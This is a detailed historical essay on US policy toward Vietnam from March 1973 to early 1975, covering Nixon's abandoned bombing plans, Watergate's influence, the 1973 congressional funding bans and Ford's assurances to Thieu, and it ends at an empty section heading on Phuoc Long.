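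The WSAG met on 13 March and favoured bombing the trail in southern Laos as soon as Hanoi had released its third group of prisoners, due on the 16th. If necessary, strikes on the demilitarised zone and the area just south of it could follow. The next day Kissinger recommended that Nixon order two or three days of strikes. He argued that the joint commissions and international inspectors had achieved nothing, and that so many North Vietnamese trucks were now driving in daylight that they caused traffic jams. Nixon approved the planning but gave no order to attack. The Nixon Presidential Library's log of their conversation that morning lists public opinion, the prisoners, a delay to the air strikes and the "response to fall of South Vietnam" among the topics.

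At an unscheduled press conference on 15 March, Nixon warned Hanoi not to lightly disregard American expressions of concern. The VVA Veteran records that many people took this as a threat to bomb.

Over breakfast on 16 March, Kissinger told Richardson that he did not expect the strikes to be militarily decisive, but thought they would convince Hanoi that Nixon was "hair-trigger" and might do anything. When Richardson objected that 48 hours of bombing would do little good, Kissinger answered: "That is not the point. It's a psychological point we must make." According to Antoine Coppolani's *Nixon's War*, Nixon had described this idea to Haldeman in 1968 as the "Madman Theory", by which North Vietnam would make peace if it believed that nobody could restrain him. But strikes meant mainly to frighten Hanoi would work only if it expected more to follow, so Nixon had to be willing to keep bombing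 if the first attacks failed.

Kissinger also told Richardson that Nixon favoured the riskier course of attacking while Hanoi still held prisoners. Four days later, on 20 March, Nixon sounded doubtful about bombing when he talked to Brent Scowcroft, who had succeeded Haig as Kissinger's deputy. Nixon cited the lack of public support for any bombing and the likely reaction in Congress, and wondered whether it was worth sending planes "to knock out a few trucks and tanks". He spoke to Haig the same afternoon. The Miller Center's *Secret White House Tapes* lists delay, congressional approval and the rationale for resuming the war among the subjects of that conversation.

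The planners had proposed 21 March for the strikes. That morning John Dean, the White House counsel, told Nixon that the investigations of the break-in at the Democrats' Watergate offices were closing in on him, and that there was "a cancer within, close to the Presidency". Nixon discussed the strikes with Haig by telephone that afternoon and again in the evening, when they talked about Kissinger's recommendations, the release of the prisoners and the likely military effect. He then postponed the strikes indefinitely.

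Nixon's military advisers had given him reasons to think he could safely wait. General Frederick Weyand, the departing American commander in Saigon, reported in early March that South Vietnam could defend itself against any attack except a massive one backed by a major power. At the end of the month Richardson called South Vietnam's position good and its prospects better, and intelligence analysts thought a large communist offensive was unlikely before the end of the year.

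Nixon was more willing to keep his promise of aid. Richardson had proposed sending South Vietnam only the replacement weapons that American forces could spare. Nixon overruled him in March and insisted on replacing losses one for one, partly because Saigon could see any reduction as a sign of weakening support.

Nixon was also still bombing Cambodia, where there was no ceasefire and the government was losing. Moorer told the WSAG on 28 March that the communists had cut the Mekong River and two of the main roads to the capital, and that South Vietnam would find it very hard to survive if they controlled its long border with Cambodia. Kissinger was scathing about the lack of ideas. He said there were a hundred ways to "make it look good while turning it over to the communists", and the group was not there to look for them. On 27 March, according to a Nixon Presidential Library log, Nixon and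 Kissinger had discussed press questions about the legal authority for the bombing. The log also refers to the enforcement of the Vietnam ceasefire, a denial of funds by the Senate, and "blame".

### Thieu at San Clemente

The last American troops left Saigon on 29 March, and on 2 April Thieu arrived at Nixon's house in San Clemente, California, for two days of talks. In January Thieu had said he would not meet Nixon without evidence that the United States would retaliate. Twelve days before the meeting, Nixon had shelved the strikes that might have provided that evidence. NZPA-Reuter's *Nixon-Thieu summit* described the trip as an attempt to win a strong personal endorsement from Nixon and disarm hostile members of Congress.

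The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With President Thieu of the Republic of Vietnam* (1973) lists Secretary of State William Rogers, Kissinger, Bunker and Bunker's successor, Graham Martin, as also taking part in the meeting on the American side. In public, Nixon and Thieu warned Hanoi in general terms, and Nixon said he would ask Congress for economic aid, according to the communiqué that Monroe Leigh (1975), the State Department's legal adviser, later attached to a memorandum. As Thieu left, Nixon assured him that "we stand with you", in remarks published by the American Presidency Project.

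Nixon's private promises to Thieu are less clear, but two documents from June give some idea of them. By then Kissinger and Le Duc Tho had drafted a new communiqué to restore the ceasefire, and Thieu was refusing to sign it. Nixon saw Saigon's ambassador, Tran Kim Phuong, on 6 June. The Nixon Presidential Library's log of the meeting has the heading "President's Commitment to Thieu at San Clemente", under which the archivists list Congress and, with question marks, an aid programme and appropriations. On 12 June Nixon wrote to Thieu about "the military and economic programs we discussed in San Clemente" and the "hard decisions" these would have involved for him.

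Both documents suggest that Nixon's private commitment was largely about aid. The "hard decisions" might have included the use of force, but he did not say so. He knew that the aid depended on Congress. He also threatened to cut it, telling Thieu that he would get only "marginal humanitarian necessities" if he refused to sign. Thieu's representative signed the next day. Nixon had returned to the method he used in January, and within ten weeks he was using a promise meant to reassure Thieu to force him to comply.

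### April: from bombing plans to new talks

By April the prisoners were home and were no longer a reason to delay bombing. The next occasion for it arose in Laos, where a separate ceasefire had been signed on 21 February. On 15 April North Vietnamese troops attacked the northern crossroads town of Tha Vieng, and Souvanna Phouma asked for American air support. Nixon approved strikes by B-52s and F-111s around the town. That evening Kissinger told Richardson the president was considering adding targets on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

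At the WSAG the next day, Kissinger argued for a much larger attack, on the trail and perhaps on North Vietnamese positions inside South Vietnam. He called it a waste to "piddle away our air power in isolated areas". He said critics at home would object as loudly to a small strike as to a large one, so the United States might as well make the communists think that "if they push us too far, then we can't be controlled". Moorer pointed out that the missiles at Khe Sanh covered the best targets on the trail. North Vietnam had violated the Paris Accords by putting them there after signing, and they now made further violations harder to punish.

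The Defense Department had a bombing plan that put about four-fifths of the effort into southern Laos. On 17 April Kissinger asked Moorer for another with the proportions reversed, so that most of the bombs would fall on North Vietnamese forces in South Vietnam. Both plans involved 80 B-52 sorties and 400 sorties a day by smaller aircraft over four days. But the fighting at Tha Vieng was dying down, and Schlesinger asked whether the administration now needed another justification. Kissinger said he would advise Nixon that the group thought the "pretext" had "expired" and that he should wait for a new one. He still wanted Moorer's plan that afternoon, because he feared Nixon would lapse into indecision. When Moorer called with it shortly before six, Kissinger told him that they had "decided to wait for the next provocation."

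The Department of Defense's historians suggest that he may have spoken to Nixon in the meantime. Kissinger complained in his memoirs that Nixon "continued to dither", and plenty of evidence supports him. But on 17 April Kissinger himself had promised to advise the president to wait.

According to Divergent Options' *U.S. Options to Respond to North Vietnam’s 1973 Violations* (2019), the United States agreed on 19 April to another round of talks with Hanoi. Nixon and Kissinger had not entirely abandoned the idea of bombing. On 20 April they discussed contingency plans for Laos and both sides of the demilitarised zone, and the Nixon Presidential Library's log for that day includes the phrase "out of control" before the conversation turns to Watergate. Three days later Kissinger concluded that Nixon would not order any retaliation. "Our strategy was becoming unhinged," he wrote.

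The United States did apply some milder pressure. At the end of April it resumed reconnaissance flights over North Vietnam, stopped clearing the mines it had laid in the North's waters, and suspended the joint commission that was discussing economic aid. When Kissinger met Le Duc Tho in May, he thought this aid was the "major card" he had left, because Hanoi badly wanted it. He traded these measures for the June communiqué and told Nixon that "we gave up nothing of substance". Nixon thought he had given Kissinger little to bargain with. Congratulating him afterwards, he said that Kissinger had gone in with "no cards" against an opponent holding "four aces".

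### How much Watergate explains

In Kissinger's account, Watergate had left Nixon "simply unable to concentrate his energies and mind on Vietnam". The timing partly supports this. Nixon shelved the March strikes on the day of Dean's warning, and by 30 April his closest aides, Haldeman and John Ehrlichman, had resigned, along with the attorney general. Nixon moved Richardson from the Pentagon to replace the attorney general, so the Defense Department lost its secretary as well.

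But Nixon had put off the strikes on 14 March, and on 20 March, the day before Dean spoke to him, he told Scowcroft why he doubted them. He cited public opinion, Congress and the small military return, all of which would have been concerns without Watergate, and did not mention the scandal. Senator Norris Cotton, a loyal Republican from New Hampshire, told Richardson that he did not want to authorise "one red cent" for further hostilities now that the troops were out. Nixon had backed down in similar circumstances before. In the autumn of 1969, as Coppolani recounts, he dropped a planned four-day assault on the North, code-named Duck Hook, after wavering between a hard line and his worries about opinion at home.

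The comparison with 1972 better supports Kissinger's case. That year Nixon mined Haiphong harbour and twice bombed the North heavily despite fierce criticism. With the same political strength in April 1973, he might well have done so again. Yet Watergate did not stop him from bombing Cambodia throughout the spring or from sending B-52s to Tha Vieng, in Laos, in mid-April. In both countries a friendly government was losing a battle, and the Laotian leader had asked for help. Nixon would not begin a new campaign to punish a build-up when no battle was under way to justify it. Watergate probably made such a campaign look riskier, more so in April than in March, but he was already doubtful.

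### Four accounts of what Nixon intended

Nixon and Kissinger always said they had meant to enforce the agreement and that Americans at home had stopped them. In *No More Vietnams*, Nixon argued that the United States had lost the war only on the political front. Kissinger wrote that he and his colleagues had sought "a decent settlement" rather than an interval before Saigon's collapse. Melvin Laird, the former defense secretary, blamed Congress for cutting off money that would have let the South fight on.

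The best support for this account comes from what Kissinger said in secret before anyone knew how the war would end. He repeatedly recommended bombing, and he was contemptuous of making a communist victory "look good". He already believed in force in 1972, when he and Nixon rejoiced in a telephone call at the effect of the B-52s and evidently thought they could still win (National Security Archive, 2008). As late as 28 December 1973, he told Schlesinger and other officials that "we should put everything we can" into Thieu's government.

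Nixon's own actions are harder to square with it. No law prevented him from resuming military action in March and April, and Richardson told a House subcommittee at the beginning of April that the president needed "no new grant of authority" to do so. If Congress kept him from acting that spring, it was only because he feared its reaction. Nixon did not put all the blame on Congress either. In his memoirs he wrote that he had wanted to turn to other parts of the world and other goals "now that the Vietnam war had ended". His letters had given Thieu little reason to expect this.

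Jeffrey Kimball, in *The Vietnam War Files* (2004), and Ken Hughes, in *Fatal Politics* (2015), argue instead that from about 1971 Nixon and Kissinger gave up on saving South Vietnam and sought only a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and the South's defeat, long enough to escape the blame. The phrase comes from the title of a 1977 book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, but Snepp thought that Kissinger and others had deceived themselves and did not accuse them of planning to abandon Saigon.

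Kimball and Hughes have strong evidence in Nixon's and Kissinger's own words. At his first secret meeting with the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, in 1971, Kissinger proposed a ceasefire of "18 months or some period" and said of Thieu's government that "if it is overthrown after we withdraw, we will not intervene". He also told Soviet leaders that the United States would stay out once about 18 months had passed. On the White House tapes, Kissinger said on 19 March 1971 that they could not have South Vietnam "knocked over" before the election. On 3 August 1972 Nixon said that South Vietnam "probably can never even survive anyway", and Kissinger answered that they needed "some formula that holds the thing together a year or two". On 6 October 1972, two days before the breakthrough in Paris, Kissinger told Nixon that "our terms will eventually destroy" Thieu.

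These statements are very hard to reconcile with Nixon's letters to Thieu, which gave no hint that American protection might lapse after 18 months. The administration was misleading Saigon, the communist powers, or both.

Kissinger's pressure for air strikes in 1973 does not refute the "decent interval" theory. Anyone who wanted an interval would have had to defend South Vietnam until it was over, and in March 1973 it had barely begun. His remark that the South must not fall "particularly in 1973" fits the theory rather well. It is harder to explain why he would fight so hard for those particular strikes if he cared only about the interval. Intelligence analysts did not expect a major offensive that year, so the supplies on the trail mainly threatened South Vietnam's long-term survival. Hughes could reply that Kissinger would not have confided in the WSAG, and that he wanted the strikes to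 preserve his own reputation. Both are possible, but if they are accepted, it is hard to imagine any evidence from that spring that would count against the theory.

Other historians have questioned how Kimball and Hughes read the tapes and transcripts. John Carland, who edited the State Department's volume on the final negotiations, wrote in 2013 that neither he nor anyone else had found documents planning a decent interval, and that the theory's proponents read it into what Nixon and Kissinger said. Luke Nichter, who has studied the tapes at length, hears no consistent policy before Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, because the two men's mood rose and fell with the news. He thinks their later conversations come much closer to the theory. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who found Hughes a good researcher, noted that he "doesn't hide his personal anger" at Nixon and Kissinger.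 Kissinger also had a reason to talk this way to Zhou, since he wanted China's help in getting a settlement. He predicted that the terms would destroy Thieu, but he did not necessarily want them to. Still, he went on to urge those terms on Thieu while assuring him that American power would make them safe.

Larry Berman reached almost the opposite conclusion in *No Peace, No Honor* (2001). He argues that Nixon expected Hanoi to break the agreement and planned to respond with a more or less permanent air war. This reading treats the promises in the letters as sincere, and it has some support in how the United States arranged its forces. After the signing, General John Vogt of the Air Force ran a headquarters at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, partly to prepare for a possible return to the air war. But if Berman is right, Nixon should have welcomed the March violations as an excuse to resume bombing.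 Instead, although he had the aircraft, the plans and a recommendation from his closest adviser, he asked whether it was worth the trouble. Watergate is a stronger explanation for Nixon's restraint in April, but his hesitation in mid-March remains a problem for Berman's argument.

Johannes Kadura offers a compromise in *The War after the War* (2016). He thinks Nixon and Kissinger had a Plan A, to keep supporting Saigon, and a Plan B, to protect America's reputation and their own if Saigon fell. This covers more of the spring record than any of the other three accounts. Replacing South Vietnam's weapons one for one and planning strikes belonged to Plan A. The conversations about the "response to fall of South Vietnam" and about "blame" look like Plan B, as far as one can judge from a list of subjects. But the two plans do not explain why Nixon chose as he did, because a president with both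 could have bombed or not bombed. Kadura also treats the two men as partners in one strategy, although Kissinger was arguing for force that spring and Nixon was avoiding it.

The simplest reading of March and April is that Nixon wrote the letters without having decided whether he would retaliate. He could have promised retaliation sincerely enough in January, when the promise required no immediate action and got him a signature, and then found in March that he did not want to accept the consequences of carrying it out. None of the evidence from that spring rules this out, and this reading does not assume either a secret plan to abandon Thieu or a firm plan to defend him. The conversations of August and October 1972 still look bad, because in them Nixon and Kissinger acknowledged that the settlement might not save the ally they were about to reassure. Coppolani, surveying the field more recently,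 still treats the choice between a cynical interval and a real will to defend the South as an open question.

Hughes argues that Hanoi signed only after learning that it could conquer the South if it waited a year or two. North Vietnam's official historians give a different account of the agreement's value. In a passage quoted by the Department of Defense, they wrote that it kept "our forces and positions in South Vietnam intact" for further attacks. This was reason enough to sign, even without a signal from Kissinger. The North did put off its final offensive until after the 18 months were up, but it also needed time to recover from its losses of 1972.

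It is unclear how much Hanoi still feared American bombing in 1973. Colonel William Le Gro, who ran intelligence for the American defence attaché's office in Saigon, later wrote in the US Army's history of the period that after December 1972 the North Vietnamese "probably never again seriously considered" that the United States might be provoked into new reprisals. Kissinger had the opposite impression after meeting Le Duc Tho in December 1973, and reported that Hanoi took recent American warnings seriously. If he was right, Hanoi still saw a threat even after Nixon had failed to act in the spring and Congress had banned bombing that summer.

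## Congress forbids further combat, June to November 1973

On 1 July 1973 Nixon signed two spending laws that barred American forces from combat anywhere in Indochina after mid-August. The dispute over the bills had begun with Cambodia, where American aircraft were still bombing the communist Khmer Rouge. Congress added North and South Vietnam to the ban only on 29 June, two days before he signed.

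### How a ban on bombing Cambodia came to cover Vietnam

That spring the Defense Department asked Congress for authority to move $450 million between its accounts, and officials admitted in hearings that the money would pay for bombing. On 10 May the House struck the request from a supplemental appropriation bill to fund federal agencies until the financial year ended on 30 June. It also barred the use of any money in the bill for combat in Cambodia and Laos. The Senate then extended the ban to money from earlier laws, so that the Pentagon could not pay for combat from another account. This version became known as the Eagleton amendment, after Senator Thomas Eagleton of Missouri.

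The vote counts below come from Voteview's roll-call database (*93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 154*, 1973), the Congressional Record (1973) of the House debate on 29 June, and a wire report in the Oregon Daily Emerald, *Nixon expected to act on anti-bomb bill* (1973).

| Date in 1973 | Chamber | Question | Countries | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May | House | Bar combat with money in the supplemental bill | Cambodia, Laos | 224–172 | Congressional Record |
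| 31 May | Senate | Bar combat with any appropriated money | Cambodia, Laos | 63–19 | Voteview |
| 25 June | House | Delay the ban until 1 September | Cambodia, Laos | 204–204, failed | Congressional Record |
| 25 June | House | Accept the Senate's ban | Cambodia, Laos | 235–172 | Voteview |
| 26 June | Senate | Give the bill final approval | Cambodia, Laos | 81–11 | Oregon Daily Emerald |
| 27 June | House | Override Nixon's veto | Cambodia, Laos | 241–173, failed | Congressional Record |
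| 27 June | Senate | Add the ban to the debt-limit bill | Cambodia, Laos | 67–29 | Voteview |
| 29 June | Senate | Bar combat from 15 August | Cambodia, Laos, both Vietnams | 64–26 | Voteview |

Nixon vetoed the supplemental bill on 27 June, and the House fell 35 votes short of overriding him. But he could not keep vetoing for long. Nine agencies were about to lose their authority to pay salaries, and opponents of the bombing had put similar bans into the debt-limit bill and the resolution that would fund the government from 1 July.

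The House Appropriations Committee proposed a compromise, a ban on combat that would take effect on 15 August. Neither its chairman, George Mahon of Texas, nor Gerald Ford, then leader of the House Republicans, had supported a cut-off date before that week. On 29 June, Ford told the House that Nixon would sign a ban from 15 August but veto any earlier date. Ford also said that if Nixon wanted military action in Southeast Asia after 15 August, he would ask Congress for authority and abide by its decision.

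Several Democrats refused to rely on unnamed White House spokesmen, so Ford telephoned Nixon. He returned and said Nixon had confirmed that everything Ford had told the House was "a commitment by him".

The committee's text covered only Cambodia and Laos. Frank Evans, a Colorado Democrat, proposed adding North and South Vietnam, since Ford had just said that the president's pledge applied to all of Southeast Asia. Ford had been reluctant to name the two countries because doing so might mean redefining "our obligations under the January cease-fire agreement". Another Democrat, Robert Giaimo, read a wire report that the White House wanted to remain free to act in both. But the senior Republican on the committee was willing to accept the amendment, and Mahon withdrew a procedural objection. The House agreed to it without a recorded vote.

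The Senate did the same that day through an amendment by William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. More senators opposed further combat than the 64–26 vote shows, because some of the strongest opponents of the war voted no. Edmund Muskie of Maine said in the Congressional Record that accepting the August deadline would mean approving the bombing of Cambodia for another 45 days. He still regretted voting for the Tonkin Gulf resolution of 1964, which presidents had used as authority for the war in Vietnam.

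Nixon vetoed a bill that would have left him free to bomb North Vietnam, then signed one that barred it. He held out for six more weeks of bombing in Cambodia and in doing so gave up the legal means of keeping his promise to Thieu. He might have lost those means later that year anyway, since senators were already pressing for a wider ban in another bill, but in June he did not try to separate North Vietnam from Cambodia in the dispute.

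### What the two laws forbade

Congress cut off money for American combat in Indochina through two laws. The broader ban was section 108 of *Public Law 93-52* (U.S. Congress, 1973), the resolution that kept the government running. It said that from 15 August "no funds herein or heretofore appropriated" could pay "directly or indirectly" for combat by American forces in, over or "from off the shores of" North Vietnam, South Vietnam, Laos or Cambodia. Section 307 of *Public Law 93-50* (U.S. Congress, 1973), the supplemental appropriation, barred the use of older money for the same purpose "after August 15". It also barred the use of the supplemental money for combat immediately, but this made no practical difference because the bill contained no money for combat.

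The laws allowed American planes to stay in Thailand and American ships to stay offshore, but barred the government from paying for them to attack. Congress did not forbid weapons, fuel or economic aid for Saigon.

Section 110 of Public Law 93-52 required specific authorisation from Congress for any aid to rebuild North Vietnam. Kissinger had bargained with the prospect of this aid in May. He now needed Congress's permission to provide it, as well as to use force against North Vietnam.

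The phrase "herein or heretofore" in the July laws did not cover money that Congress might appropriate later, so Congress kept repeating the ban. It included the ban in the defence appropriation for the next financial year, which the Senate passed 89–2 on 13 December (Voteview), and in a supplemental appropriation the following June (U.S. Congress, 1974).

### Case–Church and the War Powers Resolution

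Senators Clifford Case, a New Jersey Republican, and Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, attached a separate ban to the bill authorising the State Department's budget. It covered all four countries and, in its final form, future appropriations as well as past ones, but it did not become law until October. Many accounts mistakenly call the July ban the Case–Church amendment. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Case-Church Amendment Deadline Halts All U.S. Bombing*, for example, credits that amendment with the August deadline.

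This confusion dates from the passage of the ban. In remarks printed with the debate of 29 June, Representative Stewart McKinney credited "the Case-Church amendment" with adding North and South Vietnam to section 307, although Evans had proposed that change. McKinney also listed Thailand, which section 307 does not name. The confusion is understandable, since Case and Church took part in the bargaining over the August date and the three provisions had much the same effect on Vietnam.

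Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto on 7 November 1973, limiting any president's power to use military force anywhere in the world. A president who sent forces into hostilities would have to report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress approved, the deployment would have to end after 60 to 90 days, as the Vietnam War Commemoration's *War Powers Act Becomes Law* explains.

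On its own, the War Powers Resolution would have allowed much of what Nixon had promised. A president could have repeated the eleven-day bombing of December 1972, reported it to Congress and finished well within the 60-day limit. The funding ban made even one day of such bombing unlawful, so it was a far greater obstacle to keeping the promise than the better-known resolution.

### What members of Congress knew

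Members of Congress had good reason to think Nixon might bomb Vietnam again. He had publicly warned Hanoi in March, and he and Thieu had issued another warning at San Clemente in April. Just before that meeting, Ron Nessen, then a television reporter, asked Defense Secretary Richardson whether Thieu would get a guarantee of American military force. Richardson said it would not be appropriate to describe the talks in advance. Nessen recalled the exchange as Ford's press secretary in the White House's *News Conference #187* (1975). At the same conference, a journalist said Thieu had told interviewers that he expected American air power in response to massive violations.

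According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations*, Congress designed the ban partly to keep Nixon from sending back troops or bombers if North Vietnam broke the ceasefire. Members knew that Nixon was threatening Hanoi, but they did not know that he had promised Thieu in writing to carry out the threat, or that he had used the promise to get Thieu's signature.

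On 29 June, Mahon told the House that "we have specific obligations under the January cease-fire agreement" towards North and South Vietnam and must keep them. Neither he nor Ford said what these obligations were, but both seem to have meant the published agreement, which did not oblige the United States to punish a breach. In the Senate that day, Muskie asked what Congress would gain from an end to combat in Vietnam, since "we were sold" that in January. He thought it would be worth something only if Nixon had plans for Vietnam "which he has not disclosed".

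### Nixon's silence

Nixon had several chances that week to tell Congress about his assurances. In his veto message, *Veto of the Supplemental Appropriations Bill* (Nixon, 1973), he argued that a halt would remove the communists' reason to negotiate over Cambodia and might hand that country to Hanoi. He added that it would endanger the balance on which he had judged the Vietnam agreement acceptable, and would harm American credibility far beyond Indochina. The closest he came to mentioning a promise was a reference to "our national commitment" to the Vietnam settlement, and he did not name Thieu.

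He was equally silent four days later. In his July *Statement on Signing the Second Supplemental and Continuing Appropriations Bills*, Nixon (1973) wrote that he would ask Congress for help if the peace required further action that year. He had promised the House roughly the same thing through Ford, but this was very different from his promise to Thieu in January that the United States would respond "with full force" to a violation.

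Nixon had previously signed a bill while objecting to part of it. In 1971 Congress passed an amendment calling on him to set a date for withdrawal from Vietnam. He signed the bill but declared the section "without binding force or effect" and said it would not change his policies. A president can ignore a statement of policy more easily than a ban on spending. Still, if Nixon thought the 1973 ban would force the country to break its word, he could have said so when he signed it.

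Ford's administration later emphasized this silence. Nessen pointed out in April 1975 that Nixon "did not raise this issue" when he signed a law that would have made it illegal to carry out any secret military commitment. Ford told Senator James Abourezk in a May 1975 letter, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nixon* (1975), that the administration had always opposed the ban "on the merits of policy" and never because of private assurances. Both men had an interest in saying this, because they were defending the decision not to treat the letters as commitments, but the veto message and the signing statement support their account.

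Nixon may have believed he had made a promise and kept quiet about it because disclosure would have hurt him. Members of Congress who already suspected him of planning another air war would have had proof, and they would have asked why he had not reported the letters under the Case Act. If the letters were binding agreements that took effect with the Paris Accords, the two foreign affairs committees should have had them by 28 March, six weeks before the first House vote on Cambodia. Nixon could still have shown the committees the letters in secret. Instead, he let Congress ban the retaliation without knowing that he had promised it, which suggests that he valued secrecy more than his chances of keeping the promise.

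### Did Watergate make the ban possible?

Congressional opposition to the war began long before Watergate, though Nixon's defenders often say that Congress could never have passed the ban if the scandal had not weakened him. Until 1973 that opposition usually failed in the House. In June 1970 the Senate voted to limit operations in Cambodia through an amendment by Church and John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican. The House rejected it on 9 July, according to *This Day In History*, and in January 1971 Congress enacted only a ban on ground troops there. In the autumn of 1972 even the Senate fell just short of ending support for the war.

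The best evidence against the Watergate explanation comes from January 1973, when the scandal had barely touched Nixon. On 2 January, House Democrats, who held the majority, voted 154–75 among themselves to cut off money for the war once the troops were out and the prisoners were free. On 4 January, Senate Democrats, also in the majority, voted 36–12 for the same policy. These votes had no legal force, but their conditions did not depend on Watergate, and both had been met by 1 April, when North Vietnam released the last known American prisoner.

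Public opinion also turned against re-intervention early. In a Gallup poll at the end of January, a large majority opposed bombing North Vietnam if it tried to take over the South after the American withdrawal. Nixon was citing the lack of public support in March, before John Dean warned him about Watergate.

The timing of the House votes gives more support to the Watergate explanation. The House first voted against the bombing on 10 May, ten days after Nixon's closest aides resigned and a week before the Senate's televised Watergate hearings opened. It accepted the Senate's ban on 25 June, the day Dean began testifying against Nixon at those hearings. But the troops and prisoners had also come home since the last Congress, so the votes alone cannot show which change mattered more.

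Members' statements suggest that the war was their main reason for forbidding combat. Muskie complained that Nixon was defying Congress over executive privilege, his claimed right to withhold documents and testimony, and over impoundment, his refusal to spend money Congress had appropriated. He did not mention Watergate. Wayne Hays, an Ohio Democrat, had always opposed restricting the president in Southeast Asia, but he now promised to vote for every amendment that would end the war because he was tired of "dancing a jig" in Washington while Nixon was in San Clemente.

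Even in the week of Dean's testimony, Nixon had enough votes in the House, 173, to sustain his veto. He gave way because the government was running out of money. Watergate may well have moved some votes and made him less willing to risk a shutdown, and without it he might have won a later cutoff date or kept Vietnam out of the ban. Even then, it is much less likely that he could have persuaded Congress to pay for a new bombing campaign over Vietnam.

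The Watergate scandal probably mattered more to the War Powers Resolution. Congress lacked the two-thirds majority to override a Nixon veto in June, but it overrode his veto of the resolution in November, less than three weeks after he had the Watergate special prosecutor dismissed and Attorney General Richardson resigned in protest.

### Did Congress destroy a workable guarantee?

The first argument against Congress is that it undermined deterrence. Hanoi only had to believe that Nixon might bomb, and he had done so twice in 1972 when many people thought he would not dare. The aircraft were still in Thailand. Congress set a public date after which North Vietnam could violate the agreement without fear of lawful American attack. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican, made a similar argument about Cambodia on 29 June. He called the deadline "slow poison" and said the other side now had only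 to wait a few weeks.

This is a serious argument, and the ban did weaken the United States' position with Hanoi. Even a president who did not intend to bomb would have been better off if Hanoi had been unsure of his intentions. Members of Congress could have ended the bombing of Cambodia, their main concern, without naming Vietnam in the ban.

Congress had never agreed to the guarantee. Nixon had promised to use money that only Congress could provide, but he had not told members about the promise or asked them to approve it, so they could hardly weigh the consequences of breaking it. If he had disclosed it in January, they might have endorsed a limited form of it. More likely they would have refused, and Thieu would have learned before he signed that he could not rely on Nixon's promise.

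The guarantee had also weakened by June, because Nixon had let the first violations pass when no law stopped him from acting. The ban did not immediately lead to an invasion, and in July Hanoi's Politburo decided that all-out war was still not feasible. The threat had some value left when Congress removed it, but whether it would have prevented the eventual offensive depends on how one judges Nixon's hesitation that spring.

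American bombing in Indochina ended on 15 August. To retaliate after that, a president would have to persuade both houses to pass a new law, probably while North Vietnam was already attacking. Nixon's successor would face the same restriction, and would have no money to carry out Nixon's promise even if he adopted it as his own. During the House debate, Ford had also given his personal word that he would not seek any extension unless the president first asked Congress for authority. He became president fourteen months later, so he would have to make that request himself.

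## Ford's renewed promise and the fall of South Vietnam, August 1974 to April 1975

Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974, and Gerald Ford sent Thieu a personal message the same day. In the text published by the Office of the Historian, Ford wrote that "the existing commitments this nation has made in the past are still valid" and that he would fully honour them, but he did not say what they were. Eight months later, with North Vietnam's army closing in on Saigon, Thieu asked Ford to honour the commitment in Nixon's letters.

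### What Ford renewed

Ford repeated the assurance in public on 12 August, telling Congress that "we stand by our commitments". Kissinger, by then secretary of state as well as national security adviser, had the passage delivered to Le Duc Tho, according to the Office of the Historian. The administration thus gave Hanoi, as a warning, much the same message it had given Saigon as reassurance.

When Ford renewed Nixon's promises to Thieu in August 1974, he may not have known what they were. He had been a congressman when Nixon wrote to Thieu, and nothing in his own correspondence with Thieu suggests that he had read the letters by then. On 8 April 1975 a White House aide, Kathy Troia, was still sending copies to a general on the staff. Her set, now at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, held six letters from 1972 and none from January 1973, when Nixon had promised to respond "with full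 force". Kissinger, Ford's chief foreign policy adviser, certainly knew about the January letters and could have told Ford how Thieu would read the August message.

Ford's February 1975 reply to Thieu shows how little a president might have to do with such assurances. The State Department drafted it, Ambassador Graham Martin and the National Security Council staff amended it, and Ford signed it. The staff then found that Thieu had sent two letters, not one. William Stearman, a staff member, asked Brent Scowcroft to approve a rewritten first page "without sending it to the President". On that page, Ford assured Thieu that the United States would keep pressing for "the full implementation" of the Paris Accords.

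Thieu's replies, in the same Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library collection, suggest what he thought he could still ask for. On 21 August he thanked Ford for assurances about continuity and about the "adequate amount" of aid that South Vietnam could eventually get. In September he wrote that his government had signed the Paris Accords on the assumptions that the Soviet Union and China would restrain Hanoi and that the United States would supply the equipment and economic help the South needed. He said the first assumption had proved empty, but he was convinced that Ford would make good the second. He did not mention retaliation in that letter or in January 1975, when he recalled signing in the conviction that the South would get "adequate means to defend ourselves" if the communists attacked again.

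For seven months, Thieu described the American promise in his letters to Ford as a promise of aid. He knew about the funding ban and may have thought it unwise to ask for something Ford could not lawfully give. He may also have been saving the request for an emergency. Little in these letters would have alerted Ford that Thieu was counting on bombers.

Thieu also kept asking for public support. In September he wanted a meeting and a solemn restatement of the two countries' goals, and in January he asked Ford to denounce Hanoi's violations. Ford renewed the earlier private assurance, but only in private letters. He wrote in late October that American policy "remains unchanged" and in February that he shared Thieu's concern. A draft of the February cable to the embassy would have allowed Thieu to publish the exchange if he thought it useful. In the version it sent, the Office of the Historian's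 *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Vietnam* (1975), the State Department left out that offer and told the embassy only that Washington did not intend to publish the letters.

### The shrinking of American aid

Congress usually authorises aid up to a limit before it appropriates the money, and it often appropriates less. In fiscal year 1973, which ended in June 1973, American military aid to South Vietnam came to about $2.3 billion. For fiscal 1974 the administration wanted $1.6 billion, but Congress authorised $1.126 billion. The House refused in the spring of 1974 to raise that limit, and South Vietnam received about $1 billion. For fiscal 1975 the administration asked for $1.45 billion, and Congress authorised $1 billion but appropriated only $700 million.

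Kissinger later told senators that military aid had been cut by half and then by another third. A fourfold rise in fuel prices made the cuts worse. The budget for 1975, printed in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Emergency Military Assistance and Economic and Humanitarian Aid to South Vietnam, 1975* (1975), set aside $266 million for ammunition but less than $5 million for tanks, vehicles and weapons. That left almost no money for the one-for-one replacement of South Vietnam's losses that Nixon had insisted on in March 1973.

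Nixon had never named a sum, so Congress did not break a specific promise by making these cuts. But in his September letter, Thieu called the aid Congress had voted "utterly inadequate" and warned that the cuts might tempt the North into an all-out offensive.

### Phuoc Long: the attack and the American response

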